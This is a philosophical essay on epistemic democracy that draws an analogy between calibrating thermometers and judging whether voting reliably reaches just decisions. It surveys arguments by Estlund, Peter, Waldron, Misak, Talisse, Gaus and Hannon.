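We could also trust a thermometer because it is right at temperatures we already know, but then we have to explain how we know them. Impurities make water boil at a higher temperature, and experimenters eventually found that even the boiling point was less steady than they had thought. Thermometers that agree at the known temperatures can also disagree between them. In the table above, the water thermometer agrees with the other two at 0 and 100, but differs from the mercury thermometer by 20 degrees when the mercury thermometer reads 25.

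Estlund's list of disasters is the political counterpart of these fixed points, and critics raise both difficulties against it. They say that people dispute what belongs on the list, and that a country that avoids disasters may still decide ordinary questions badly. But the history of thermometers is more encouraging than Williams suggests. When experimenters found that the temperature of boiling water varied, they switched to the steam above it, which was steadier. A doubtful fixed point helped them find a better one, and in politics famine is already a better fixed point than war.

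Extra fixed points would also help. If chemists had known even one temperature halfway up the scale, they could have seen which liquids gave wrong readings there. Political researchers could look for failures well short of disaster that almost everyone considers bad, whatever their politics, such as the conviction of people whom DNA evidence later clears, the poisoning of a town's water supply, or a bridge that collapses because nobody inspected it. A record of such cases could show whether a country is careful only when catastrophe threatens. We would still learn little from it about questions where people disagree about what counts as failure.

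### Mutual adjustment

Scientists did neither of these things on its own. According to Chang, they improved thermometers and their understanding of temperature together, each time using one to correct the other, a process he calls epistemic iteration. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids expanded when things felt hotter, and built thermoscopes, which showed rises and falls in temperature but had no numbered scale. Then, when the two disagreed, they trusted the thermoscope over touch, even though touch had been their reason for trusting it. In Isaac's example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite. Trusting the thermoscope gave people a more regular picture of the world.

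In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. An object cannot have two temperatures at once, so at least some of the mercury thermometers had to be wrong. The agreement among air thermometers did not prove them correct, since they could all be wrong in the same way.

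*Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why many philosophers no longer consider the circle vicious. We can't say what temperature is without saying what counts as measuring it, and we can't say what counts as measuring it without saying what temperature is, but we can improve both answers together. The circle seems hopeless only if we require a starting point that presupposes nothing.

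Williams considers this the best of the three ways out, and thinks epistemic democrats should prefer something similar. Suppose experts believe that the last election was reliable and that the war the new government started was justified. Later research shows that their information about the war was false, so they change their minds about it. They then ask whether the voters who chose that government were as competent as they had seemed. They keep revising both judgements until the two fit together.

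But people who disagree about a decision can hold equally coherent views. A supporter of conscription may conclude that the vote was sound and its result right, while an opponent may conclude that fear of the neighbour distorted the vote and that its result was wrong. Each can think that the other misjudges the voters because she misjudges conscription. Regnault could eliminate a type of thermometer because its readings contradicted one another, but the same test need not eliminate either citizen's view, since both can be consistent.

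Agreement between evaluators is stronger evidence if they would tend to make different mistakes. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Some of his critics instead timed how long a hot object took to cool, while others measured the expansion of air. NYU notes quote Chang's judgement that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength lay in "their agreement with each other". Such different methods were unlikely to all be wrong in the same way, and Wedgwood's figures did turn out to be far too high. Political scientists who went to the same universities and share most of their values provide much weaker evidence when they agree that an election went well.

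### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that such circles arise in modern physics as well as in early science. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves of the kind Weber reported, or the new detectors were not good enough. A good detector registers the waves if they are there, so physicists had to know whether there was anything to detect before they could tell whether the new detectors were good. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He concluded that evidence and logic alone had not ended the dispute, and that physicists had relied partly on their opinions of one another.

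The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can test a detector by calibrating it. Weber's critics fed artificial pulses of known energy into their bars, and their equipment detected the pulses better than Weber's did. They could do this without knowing whether any real waves were arriving. *Measurement in Science* describes a simpler case from Franklin and his colleagues. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so using one to test whether objects expand when heated seems circular. But one can first check the thermometer against a gas thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of a fixed volume of gas.

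Collins replied that calibration assumes the artificial signal is sufficiently like the real one. Weber maintained that his method was better suited to real waves than to the pulses. Franklin, however, could also point to a mistake that anyone could recognise, whatever they believed about gravitational waves. Weber had reported that his detector and another laboratory's had registered signals at the same moment, but he had misread the time on the records, and the signals were more than four hours apart.

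Calibration has since become ordinary practice. Before physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, a few members of the team secretly put a false signal into the data to see whether their colleagues would find it, and they did.

Organisers could similarly test an assembly of randomly chosen citizens by slipping a forged statistic into the evidence on conscription and seeing whether discussion exposed it. If discussion repeatedly exposed such forgeries, both camps would have a reason to trust the assembly's handling of evidence. But an opponent of conscription could reply, as Weber did, that a response to artificial signals shows little about the response to real ones. Physicists can debate this reply because they have a theory of how a gravitational wave affects an aluminium bar, but there is no shared theory of how injustice affects a voter.

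Mistakes like Weber's four hours have closer political equivalents. A miscounted ballot, a forged intelligence report or a closed polling station is a fault by anyone's standard. Citizens can often use such faults to show that a vote deserves less trust, even if they don't know which decision was right. It is harder to show that a vote without such faults deserves much trust, because it may have other faults that only people with the right view of justice would notice.

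### Does justice affect voters as heat affects mercury?

By the psychologist Denny Borsboom's definition, a test is valid only if the thing being tested exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Mercury rises in a thermometer, for example, because heat makes it expand. Similarly, a questionnaire on English comprehension is valid only if people score higher because they understand more English. By this standard, a vote measures justice only if the justice or injustice of a policy affects how people vote.

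The best reply is that the facts that make a policy unjust do affect people. If conscription is unjust because it ruins young people's health and wastes a year of their lives, then conscripts will suffer, their families will notice, and some will vote against it. Injustice can therefore influence votes. But the suffering would influence votes in this way whether or not it made conscription unjust. Supporters see the same injured conscripts and consider the harm regrettable but fair. Saying that one side is responding to injustice, and not merely to hardship, requires a prior judgment about which hardships a state may impose.

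A defender might also point out that mathematicians are very reliable about numbers, even though numbers don't act on them as heat acts on mercury, so not all knowledge requires causal contact. But mathematicians have proofs, which people with different outlooks can check line by line, and which usually end their disagreements. The example shows that a procedure could be reliable about justice without causal contact, but it gives no reason to think that voting is.

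A related difficulty arises if the truths that voters are supposed to follow could not have been different. We can test a thermometer by cooling the water and seeing whether the reading falls. Similarly, to say that voters follow justice seems to mean that they would have voted differently if justice had required something different. But many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different. If it is wrong to torture people for fun, no change in the world could have made it right. On the standard theory of such conditionals, any statement that begins with an impossible "if" is automatically true. It would then be true that voters would have changed their votes if basic justice had been different, and also true that they would not have. Both statements would be true of a coin toss as well, so this test could not show that voters follow basic justice any better than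 a coin toss does.

Part of the answer is that circumstances can change even if basic principles cannot. Many people think conscription is justified only when a country faces a serious threat. Sweden stopped calling up conscripts in 2010 and decided in 2017 to start again, as relations with Russia got worse. People who think a serious threat justifies conscription can treat both decisions as signs that Swedish democracy responds to what justice requires. A pacifist will say that conscription was wrong all along and that Sweden made a mistake in bringing it back. Changes like these can show that decisions respond to a particular principle, but not that the principle is correct.

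A more general answer is to understand reliability as being right over a range of questions with different answers, without imagining that any one answer might have been different. Seven times eight could not have been anything but 56, so it makes little sense to ask what a calculator would have shown if the answer had been different. But by trying other calculations, we can still discover that a calculator that always displays 56 is broken. The claim that voters are reliable about justice makes sense on this understanding, though to test it in the same way we would need a range of questions about justice with answers we already know.

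### Will citizens converge?

Scientists who start with different assumptions often reach the same result. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard quantity of a substance. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin estimated it from the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge of a single electron by watching drops of oil, and compared it with the known charge of a mole of electrons. Others used the blue of the sky or the radiation from hot objects. The methods relied on different theories but gave similar values.

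Isaac argues that this agreement is evidence about the world and not just about the scientists, because no single theory or instrument could have produced it. He adds that agreement on a number is especially hard to reach by chance. If three methods each produced a three-digit number at random, they would all agree about once in 800,000 attempts. Three random answers to a yes-or-no question agree one time in four, so even a surprising consensus on conscription would be weaker evidence than the consensus on Avogadro's constant.

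Defenders of moral progress can answer that citizens have converged on some important questions. Evangelical Christians, utilitarians and believers in natural rights all came to condemn slavery, for quite different reasons. We also shouldn't expect quick results, since about 150 years passed between Halley's complaint about thermometers and Regnault's experiments. People may one day agree about conscription too.

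This is a reasonable hope, but moral agreement is harder to interpret. Countries imitate one another, and powerful ones impose their laws on others, so a hundred countries with the same law may not have judged the matter independently. Earlier societies also agreed for centuries that women should not vote. Even in Isaac's example, every method assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement supported the number more directly than it supported that assumption. People who agree about slavery may likewise all assume that everyone's interests matter equally. Someone who rejects that assumption will not be persuaded by the number of arguments that lead from it to the same conclusion.

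### Evaluations that change voters

Williams points out that a report on how well elections work can change how voters behave, whereas a report on a thermometer's accuracy doesn't affect the thermometer. If experts announce that elections usually produce bad decisions, conscientious citizens may think it pointless to study the issues, which would make elections worse. A favourable report may encourage them to take more trouble. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls such knowledge interactive, because describing people can change them.

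Accurate reports are still possible. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can in principle publish a correct election forecast even if voters react to it, by choosing a figure that allows for the reaction. Experts on voters' reliability could do the same, but more than one figure might turn out to be correct. Suppose that voters decide rightly 70 per cent of the time if the published figure is above 60 per cent, and only 45 per cent of the time if it is lower. Experts could then accurately report either 70 or 45 per cent, and by publishing the higher figure they would help to make it true.

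Most people would probably want experts to be encouraging, but citizens who know that experts have a good reason to encourage them will take the encouragement less seriously. Williams adds that researchers have careers to protect and may confirm the prejudices of the institutions that employ them. Experts would also need some way to tell whether voters had been right 70 or 45 per cent of the time, which brings back the original problem of having to assume which decisions are right.

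### Second opinions

For Reiss, whether a thermometer shows the *true* temperature eventually becomes an idle question, because the instrument does everything chemists want from it. Whether voters are right about conscription cannot become an idle question while the state imprisons people who refuse to serve. A citizen who distrusts the majority still has to obey it, whereas a chemist who distrusts air thermometers can use another kind. Estlund's acceptability requirement therefore sets a higher standard for a political procedure than chemists set for an instrument, since people who reasonably disagree about justice must be able to accept the grounds for trusting the procedure.

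One could reply that states also use scientific instruments to coerce people. A driver may lose her licence because of a breath test, whether or not she understands the chemistry or agrees that the device is accurate. But if she doubts the reading, a court can consider a blood test, which measures alcohol in a different way. It is fair to hold the result against her because she can accept the blood test as a check on the breath test without first admitting that she was drunk.

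Estlund might say that citizens are owed only a reason, not necessarily a measurement, to think that voting does modestly better than chance. He could tell the eighteen-year-old that many people discussing a question will notice more than a few would. This reason is of the right kind because it favours neither camp, but it supports only a general expectation about votes. If the eighteen-year-old doubts the result of this vote, he can ask for a recount to check whether officials added up the ballots correctly, but he has no equivalent of the blood test to show whether the voters were right about what the state may demand of him.

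## Can the problem be avoided by not appealing to outcomes?

If nobody can check whether the voters were right about conscription, perhaps defenders of democracy should justify the vote to the eighteen-year-old without claiming that the voters were probably right. They could tell him that the vote treated him as an equal, that it followed a proper discussion, or that he already has reasons of his own to accept it. None of these answers depends on how often voters are right, but each relies on premises about equality, knowledge or people's reasons. Switching to these answers helps only if fewer reasonable citizens reject those premises than reject any particular view of justice.

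### Equal standing

Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common policy but disagree about what it should be. A country cannot both have conscription and not have it, so some people will not get the policy they favor. Waldron thinks majority voting settles such disagreements respectfully. It does not require the losers to pretend they agree, and it gives each person's opinion as much weight as possible while weighting everyone's equally. A coin toss also treats people equally, but it gives their opinions no weight.

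Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, accepts this description of politics but objects that Waldron has not explained why we should take disagreements seriously. If one camp is mistaken about conscription, it isn't obvious why its view should count at all.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally, but that people misjudge one another's interests and tend to favour their own. If a small group decided what equal treatment meant, everyone else would have reason to suspect that it had confused the common interest with its own. People therefore need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals, even while they disagree about what justice requires, and an equal vote lets them see this.

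Niko Kolodny, in "Rule Over None II" (2014), is more concerned with hierarchy. A servant may have no complaint about the orders of a kind and sensible master, but he can still object to being the master's inferior. Governments issue commands that nobody can easily escape, and Kolodny thinks that citizens with less opportunity to influence those commands become the inferiors of citizens with more. Good decisions would not remove this complaint, so a defence that does not appeal to outcomes can use it. By itself, though, the complaint does not favour voting over a lottery, since a lottery would not make anyone another person's inferior.

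In 1997, Estlund raised a further difficulty for theories that value only equal influence. A persuasive argument gives the person who makes it more influence than others, so such a theory would have to treat good arguments as an unfair advantage. He doubted that anyone really held such a theory. Kolodny can avoid the problem because he asks for equal *opportunities* for influence, and someone with a good argument may just be making better use of them.

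Suppose a country counts every vote equally, and its voters keep electing governments that refuse to quarantine travellers. Three epidemics follow, each of which a quarantine would have stopped. When the government issues its next health regulations, a citizen might agree that he had as much say as anyone and still doubt that he has a duty to obey. Waldron could reply that nobody else had a better right to decide. That may be a good reason not to seize power from the voters, but it doesn't explain why the citizen should obey.

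Christiano accepts that a majority can lose its authority by violating the equality that gave it that authority, for example by taking away a minority's vote. But a procedure that results in an epidemic killing rich and poor alike need not violate anyone's equality. We can explain why it has lost its authority over the citizen only by mentioning its terrible results.

A defender of equality can therefore add that a procedure must avoid disasters, without claiming that it usually finds the right answer. Her defence would still appeal to outcomes, but only to set a minimum, so she would need much less evidence than Estlund does. Facts about epidemics and famines would be enough, and she would not have to show that voters tend to be right about conscription.

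It would also depend on her premise about equality. Both camps in the conscription dispute probably accept equal votes, so this premise divides them much less than any view of what a state may demand of the young. But the premise has to be that people should have equal *power*, not just that their interests matter equally, and many thoughtful people accept only the weaker claim. Peter, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, gives the example of Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, who are egalitarians about how a society should distribute goods but would sacrifice political equality for greater equality overall. Some contemporary Confucian philosophers want to give more power to people of proven merit because they expect such people to govern better for everyone. The appeal to equal standing therefore works best among people who already accept equal votes. It gives epistocrats little reason to change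 their minds, and they were among the people the argument from reliability was meant to answer.

### Does reliability make voting redundant?

Peter argues that anyone who defends democracy by its reliability undermines her own case. She imagines a town that is thinking of building a bridge. The decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable, and the town engineer, who is competent to judge, concludes that it would. Holding a vote on its stability would be redundant, or perhaps even crazy. Peter generalises from such cases to what she calls the authority dilemma:

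- If somebody has the expertise to tell which decision is correct, the town should follow that person, and its decision will not be democratic.
- If the town insists on voting anyway, it needs some reason for voting other than finding the correct decision.

She thinks Estlund faces this dilemma too, although he requires only that the procedure be reliable in general, not that each decision be correct. To show that it is reliable, someone must be able to say which decisions are correct, and the town could ask that person instead. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen drew a similar conclusion in 1955, writing that democracy would be impossible if people could know an objective common good.

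The dilemma seems to confuse knowing how well a procedure has done with knowing what it should decide next. People can judge how reliable weather forecasters are by checking past forecasts against the weather that followed, but they still need forecasters to predict tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a town could learn from twenty finished bridges how well its council chooses designs, even if no engineer could be sure about the twenty-first.

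Peter similarly concedes that an argument from the jury theorem may escape the dilemma if it starts from a situation where nobody knows the correct decision. She would call such an argument procedural, since people defer to the vote because they have no independent way to assess claims about the correct decision. But the theorem gives them a reason to defer only if voters are better than chance, so the argument still relies on a claim about reliability, even if it is called procedural.

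Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, answers the dilemma by proposing that researchers test democratic methods on questions with uncontroversial answers. In one of his examples, a logic puzzle, people see four cards and have to work out which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". If the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the correct choice is A and 7. Only about 15 per cent of people solve this kind of puzzle alone, but up to 80 per cent do so after discussing it in a group. Hannon also cites assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. Researchers can test what the members know about an issue before and after they discuss it, without deciding which policy is best.

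This is a good answer to the charge that a defence based on reliability is incoherent, but much weaker evidence that democracies are reliable. Most people recognise the solution to the card puzzle once somebody explains it, whereas many opponents of conscription remain unconvinced after somebody clearly explains the case for it. Hannon accepts that we should be cautious about generalising from one kind of question to another, and that small, moderated assemblies differ greatly from national politics.

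### Valuing the discussion itself

Peter's own theory, which she set out in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, drops the independent standard. A decision is legitimate if it results from a discussion that is both politically and epistemically fair. To explain epistemic fairness, she borrows four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino proposed for scientific communities:

1. There are recognised public places in which to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
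2. People on both sides respond to criticism.
3. The community has public standards for judging claims, and members can criticise these too.
4. Intellectual authority is roughly equal, so that wealth or political power does not pass for knowledge.

In a debate on conscription, the defence ministry would have to publish its assumptions and answer its critics, and nobody could dismiss a former conscript's evidence because of his low rank. Peter thinks this theory also makes better sense of people who go on objecting after a vote. If the aim is to find a correct answer, persistent dissenters tend to look mistaken, but on her view they may be drawing attention to a problem others have not yet understood.

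She supports the theory with two premises. One is that reasonable people will always have different values. The other is that respecting them means treating them as agents who set their own goals, not just as recipients of well-being, and so letting them take part in choosing how to live together. Both premises are less divisive than a theory of just taxation. But an epistocrat could accept them and still give a doctor two votes and another citizen one, on the grounds that a citizen who speaks in the debate and casts one vote has taken part.

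Peter also replies to the argument about the coin, saying that a coin toss would lose everything people learn from discussion, including how they come to see the problem and which options they consider. But in Estlund's version of the lottery, the draw comes after the discussion, so none of this is lost. To explain what is wrong with that lottery, Peter needs a reason to count votes after the discussion.

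Estlund had argued in 1997 that any theory of this kind turns out to be about either outcomes or fairness. If a discussion is valuable because it brings out the better reasons, those reasons must be better by some standard independent of the discussion, so the theory makes a claim about outcomes. If the discussion is valuable only because everyone gets a hearing, the theory is about fairness. Peter's use of Longino's conditions leaves her open to this objection. People should presumably respond more to good criticism than to bad. But if only the community's own standards determine which criticism is good, a community of astrologers could meet all four conditions as long as it heard and answered sceptics.

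In her 2016 chapter, Peter again treats accuracy as the standard for beliefs, though not for the legitimacy of decisions. Her main example is a proposed minimum wage. Economists, politicians and families have all looked at the evidence and disagree about whether the policy would significantly increase unemployment, and nobody can show that the other side has made a mistake. Epistemologists call people peers when they take one another to be equally likely to be wrong, as these people do. Peter argues that each side should become less confident, both out of concern for the truth and because it owes this to the other side. This duty holds even when becoming less confident makes someone's belief less accurate. For Peter, democracy is appropriate where a disagreement of this kind runs through a whole society and no expert can settle it.

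This gives democracy a sensible role, but the premises are not obviously easier to accept than Estlund's. Some philosophers deny that disagreement with a peer is any reason to change one's mind. The definition of a peer also refers to how likely people are to be wrong, so citizens have to judge one another's reliability on the questions that divide them. In Peter's example, two friends split a restaurant bill. If one works out that each owes £26 and the other says £28, both should doubt their answers. But if the other says £280, more than the whole bill, the first may ignore him. Someone who finds conscription monstrous may likewise think its supporters so clearly wrong that their disagreement is no reason for doubt.

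Peter suggests in a note that exact equality may not be necessary, as long as the parties give one another some credibility. That makes the premise easier to accept, but citizens also disagree about which questions have experts. An economist may think her profession has settled the minimum wage question, while a trade unionist disagrees. Voting on whether to leave the question to economists would already treat it as a question for voters.

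### What believers owe to evidence

Cheryl Misak, in *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000), and Robert Talisse, in *Democracy and Moral Conflict* (2009), look for premises that nobody can easily reject. They draw on the American pragmatist Charles Peirce, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
2. Anyone who takes a belief to be true is committed to answering reasons and evidence against it.
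3. The relevant evidence includes other people's arguments and experiences, even on moral questions.
4. People can exchange reasons and evidence properly only in a democracy.
5. Therefore, anyone who has beliefs is committed to supporting democracy.

The second premise has some intuitive force. Talisse points out that it would be strange to say that one believes something but always loses fair arguments about it to competent opponents. Talisse and Scott Aikin write that the conclusion is compatible with a low opinion of both democratic decisions and individual voters.

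The argument is mainly for disappointed citizens. In *Democracy and Epistemic Egalitarianism*, Gerber (2021) imagines one named Viktor, who is so disgusted by what he sees as the corrupting effects of equality that he wants a charismatic autocrat to rule. It would be hard to persuade Viktor that voters usually get things right. Misak and Talisse would instead tell him that he relies on democracy whenever he claims his complaints are true.

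In *Democracy and Moral Inquiry*, Rydenfelt thinks they rely on too narrow a notion of belief. Very little follows from the fact that believing something means believing it to be true. Dreaming that one can fly may also mean dreaming that it is true that one can fly, but that doesn't show that dreams aim at truth. Rydenfelt also finds counterexamples in Peirce, who described people who settle their opinions by clinging to what they already think or by accepting what an authority tells them. These people seem to have beliefs, but they don't count other people's arguments and experiences as evidence.

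Misak replies that clinging to an opinion is not genuine belief, and at one point she suggests that religious people have faith instead of beliefs. But she grants that a person has a genuine religious belief if she bases it on a revelation or a sacred book and would revise it for stronger reasons. Rydenfelt answers that the stronger reasons might be another revelation, not a neighbour's argument. He also thinks Misak is doing what she criticised Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel for doing. They derived democratic norms from the nature of communication, and she objected that they defined communication so narrowly that many people who talk to one another would not count as communicating.

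Misak also argues, more modestly, that if people want beliefs that will withstand experience, they should take other people's experience seriously, and that virtually everyone claims to want such beliefs. Rydenfelt again responds with one of Misak's own criticisms, her objection to Rawls that even if everyone shared certain democratic ideas, it would not follow that people ought to aim at them. That may be so, but a defender of democracy addressing her fellow citizens can reasonably start from aims they already have, though whether they share enough of them is a more serious question.

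Misak and Talisse call norms of belief "far less controversial" than moral ones. Lever and Chin, in *Democratic epistemology and democratic morality*, doubt this. Nearly everyone agrees that beliefs should follow the evidence, but people disagree about what counts as evidence. Suppose a devout man in a mostly secular country thinks scripture is the best guide to when human life begins. He gives his reasons to anyone who asks, and he listens carefully to people who know the text. He could believe that constant exposure to secular arguments would confuse him more often than it corrected him. An atheist in a devout country could believe the same about constant exposure to sermons.

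Talisse can answer that this man forms most of his beliefs the same way everyone else does. Moral disputes also have factual parts, such as whether banning abortion leads to more unsafe abortions, and he can learn about these from people who do not share his religion. This is true, and it gives him some reason to want open debate. But a few religious beliefs may determine his views on many political questions, and learning more facts of this kind won't change his mind about what God has forbidden.

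Even people who agree about evidence may not need equal votes to exchange it. Lever and Chin point out that a citizen could think her country would reason just as well if other people had two votes and she had only one. British Hong Kong had a lively press for decades under a governor its residents had not elected. Talisse argues that only democracy lets citizens monitor the conditions for inquiry and repair them, and Hong Kong's later history supports him up to a point. China imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, the city's best-known pro-democracy newspaper closed within a year, and residents could not vote out the officials responsible. This is a good reason to want rulers whom citizens can remove, but citizens could also remove their rulers under Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated. The reason also appeals to outcomes, because it is a claim about how different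 governments tend to affect free inquiry.

Lever and Chin add that the argument succeeds only if democracy is sufficient for good inquiry, not merely necessary. That seems too demanding, because democracy could be worth having for its contribution to inquiry even if good inquiry also requires other things.

Gerber instead interprets Misak and Talisse as valuing political equality as an essential part of a community of equal inquirers, not as a means of producing one. He still denies that such a community needs political equality, because its members could take a bus passenger's moral judgement as seriously as a novelist's, as Misak wants, and still accept unequal political power if someone had properly justified it.

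### Different reasons for the same procedure

Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), tries to justify shared rules without shared premises. Each person uses their own values to compare a proposed rule with having no rule on the matter. If everyone prefers the rule, it is justified to everyone, even if no two people have the same reason. Philosophers call this justification by convergence. If it were applied to majority voting, a believer could accept the procedure because she believes God guides assemblies, a follower of Rawls because she expects fairer taxes, and a libertarian because he thinks any other government would tax him more. People can rely on sectarian premises because nobody else has to accept them.

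Several procedures may pass this test. Gaus thinks a society's history, rather than philosophical argument, usually determines which of the acceptable rules its members live by. So convergence might justify majority voting in one country and Mill's scheme in another.

It also does not remove outcomes from the argument. Each citizen judges the procedure partly by what he expects it to decide, and a group that expects to lose may have no reason to accept it. Suppose two camps disagree about every issue. Each counts a decision it wins as +1 and a decision it loses as −1. Having a peaceful way to settle an issue, whatever the result, is worth *s* to both. If a camp expects to win a share *w* of the decisions, its average gain from accepting the procedure, compared with having none, is:

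*s* + *w* − (1 − *w*) = *s* + 2*w* − 1

If *s* is 0.6, a camp has reason to accept the procedure only if it expects to win more than 20 per cent of the time. A camp that expects to win 30 per cent of the time gains 0.2 per decision, and one that expects to win 10 per cent loses 0.2. So two camps that take turns in power can both accept majority voting even if they agree only on the value of peace, but a permanent minority may not be able to accept it.

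Northern Ireland had such a minority. Unionists, mostly Protestant, won every election to its parliament from 1921 until the British government suspended it in 1972. The mostly Catholic nationalists could vote in those elections, although some university graduates and business owners had extra votes until a 1968 law abolished the practice. But even with equal votes, nationalists were too outnumbered to have a realistic prospect of governing, and many never accepted the system as legitimate. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 made the two communities share executive power and required support from both for certain important decisions. This gave nationalists a reason to accept the new institutions without first agreeing with unionists about whether Northern Ireland should exist. But such vetoes tend to protect existing laws, so people who want to change those laws may now be the ones with a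 complaint.

Rawls worried that agreements of this kind might be mere truces. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who each thought a ruler should suppress the other's faith and would have stopped tolerating it once they were strong enough. Gaus can reply that his citizens accept a procedure because of their moral values, not because they are too weak to fight. But if those values include a view of which laws are just, citizens can still lose their reason for accepting the procedure when the likely winner changes.

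### Is it reckless to bet on reliability?

Some theorists think it would be unwise to justify democracy by its reliability, even if current evidence supported it. Later evidence might show that voters decide badly, and the justification would then fail. Cristina Lafont objects that epistemic democrats are committed to whatever form of rule decides best, and to democracy only as long as democracy does. Hannon calls this worry the epistemic gamble.

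Epistemic democrats can try to make the case for democracy depend less on its reliability. Goodin and Spiekermann say that reliability may not be the main thing in democracy's favour. But they also think that incompetence would erode democracy's legitimacy, and Estlund thinks a democracy no better than random would have no authority, so evidence of unreliability could still badly damage the case for democracy. Epistemic democrats could go further and treat reliability as a bonus that the justification doesn't need. Hannon points out that this removes the risk only by giving up the epistemic defence, because equality or freedom would then have to justify democracy.

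Hannon's main answer is that an unwelcome conclusion does not show that a premise is false. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that well-off people have a duty to give away much of their money to relieve poverty. Readers who dislike this conclusion still have to find a mistake in the argument. Similarly, if a legitimate government must be reasonably good at making decisions, people can't abandon that requirement just because democracies might fail to meet it. Hannon also denies that epistemic democrats are gambling blindly, since they would give up democracy only for something that demonstrably made better decisions. That could be greater use of markets, for example, or a system of many overlapping local authorities, and need not be a dictatorship.

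He is right that fear of a conclusion is no argument against it. But much depends on where the burden of proof lies. If democracy has authority until a rival is shown to be better, democracy keeps it when agreed evidence is scarce. Estlund's theory, however, requires that democracy itself be defensible as better than random, so the same scarcity leaves its authority in doubt.

Hannon advises critics to grant that democracy makes the best decisions and then ask what this leaves out. Kolodny's example of a servant suggests one answer. Even if the master always gives sensible orders, the servant has a complaint that better orders would not resolve.

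Hannon's reply also does not remove the practical worry that citizens who value democracy only for its decisions might abandon it after a few bad ones. Gerber cites a 2020 study in which the share of people worldwide who were dissatisfied with democracy had risen from 47.9 per cent in 1995 to 57.5 per cent. He adds that people who lose faith in what democratic institutions deliver tend to become more open to autocracy. But citizens who value democracy for its fairness can be disappointed too, for instance when rich donors seem to choose the candidates.

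A mistaken change of system could also be hard to reverse. If a country took the vote away from its less educated citizens and this went badly, the people with the most reason to reverse it could no longer vote. Under equal suffrage, a supporter of epistocracy who fails to persuade the country can try again at the next election.
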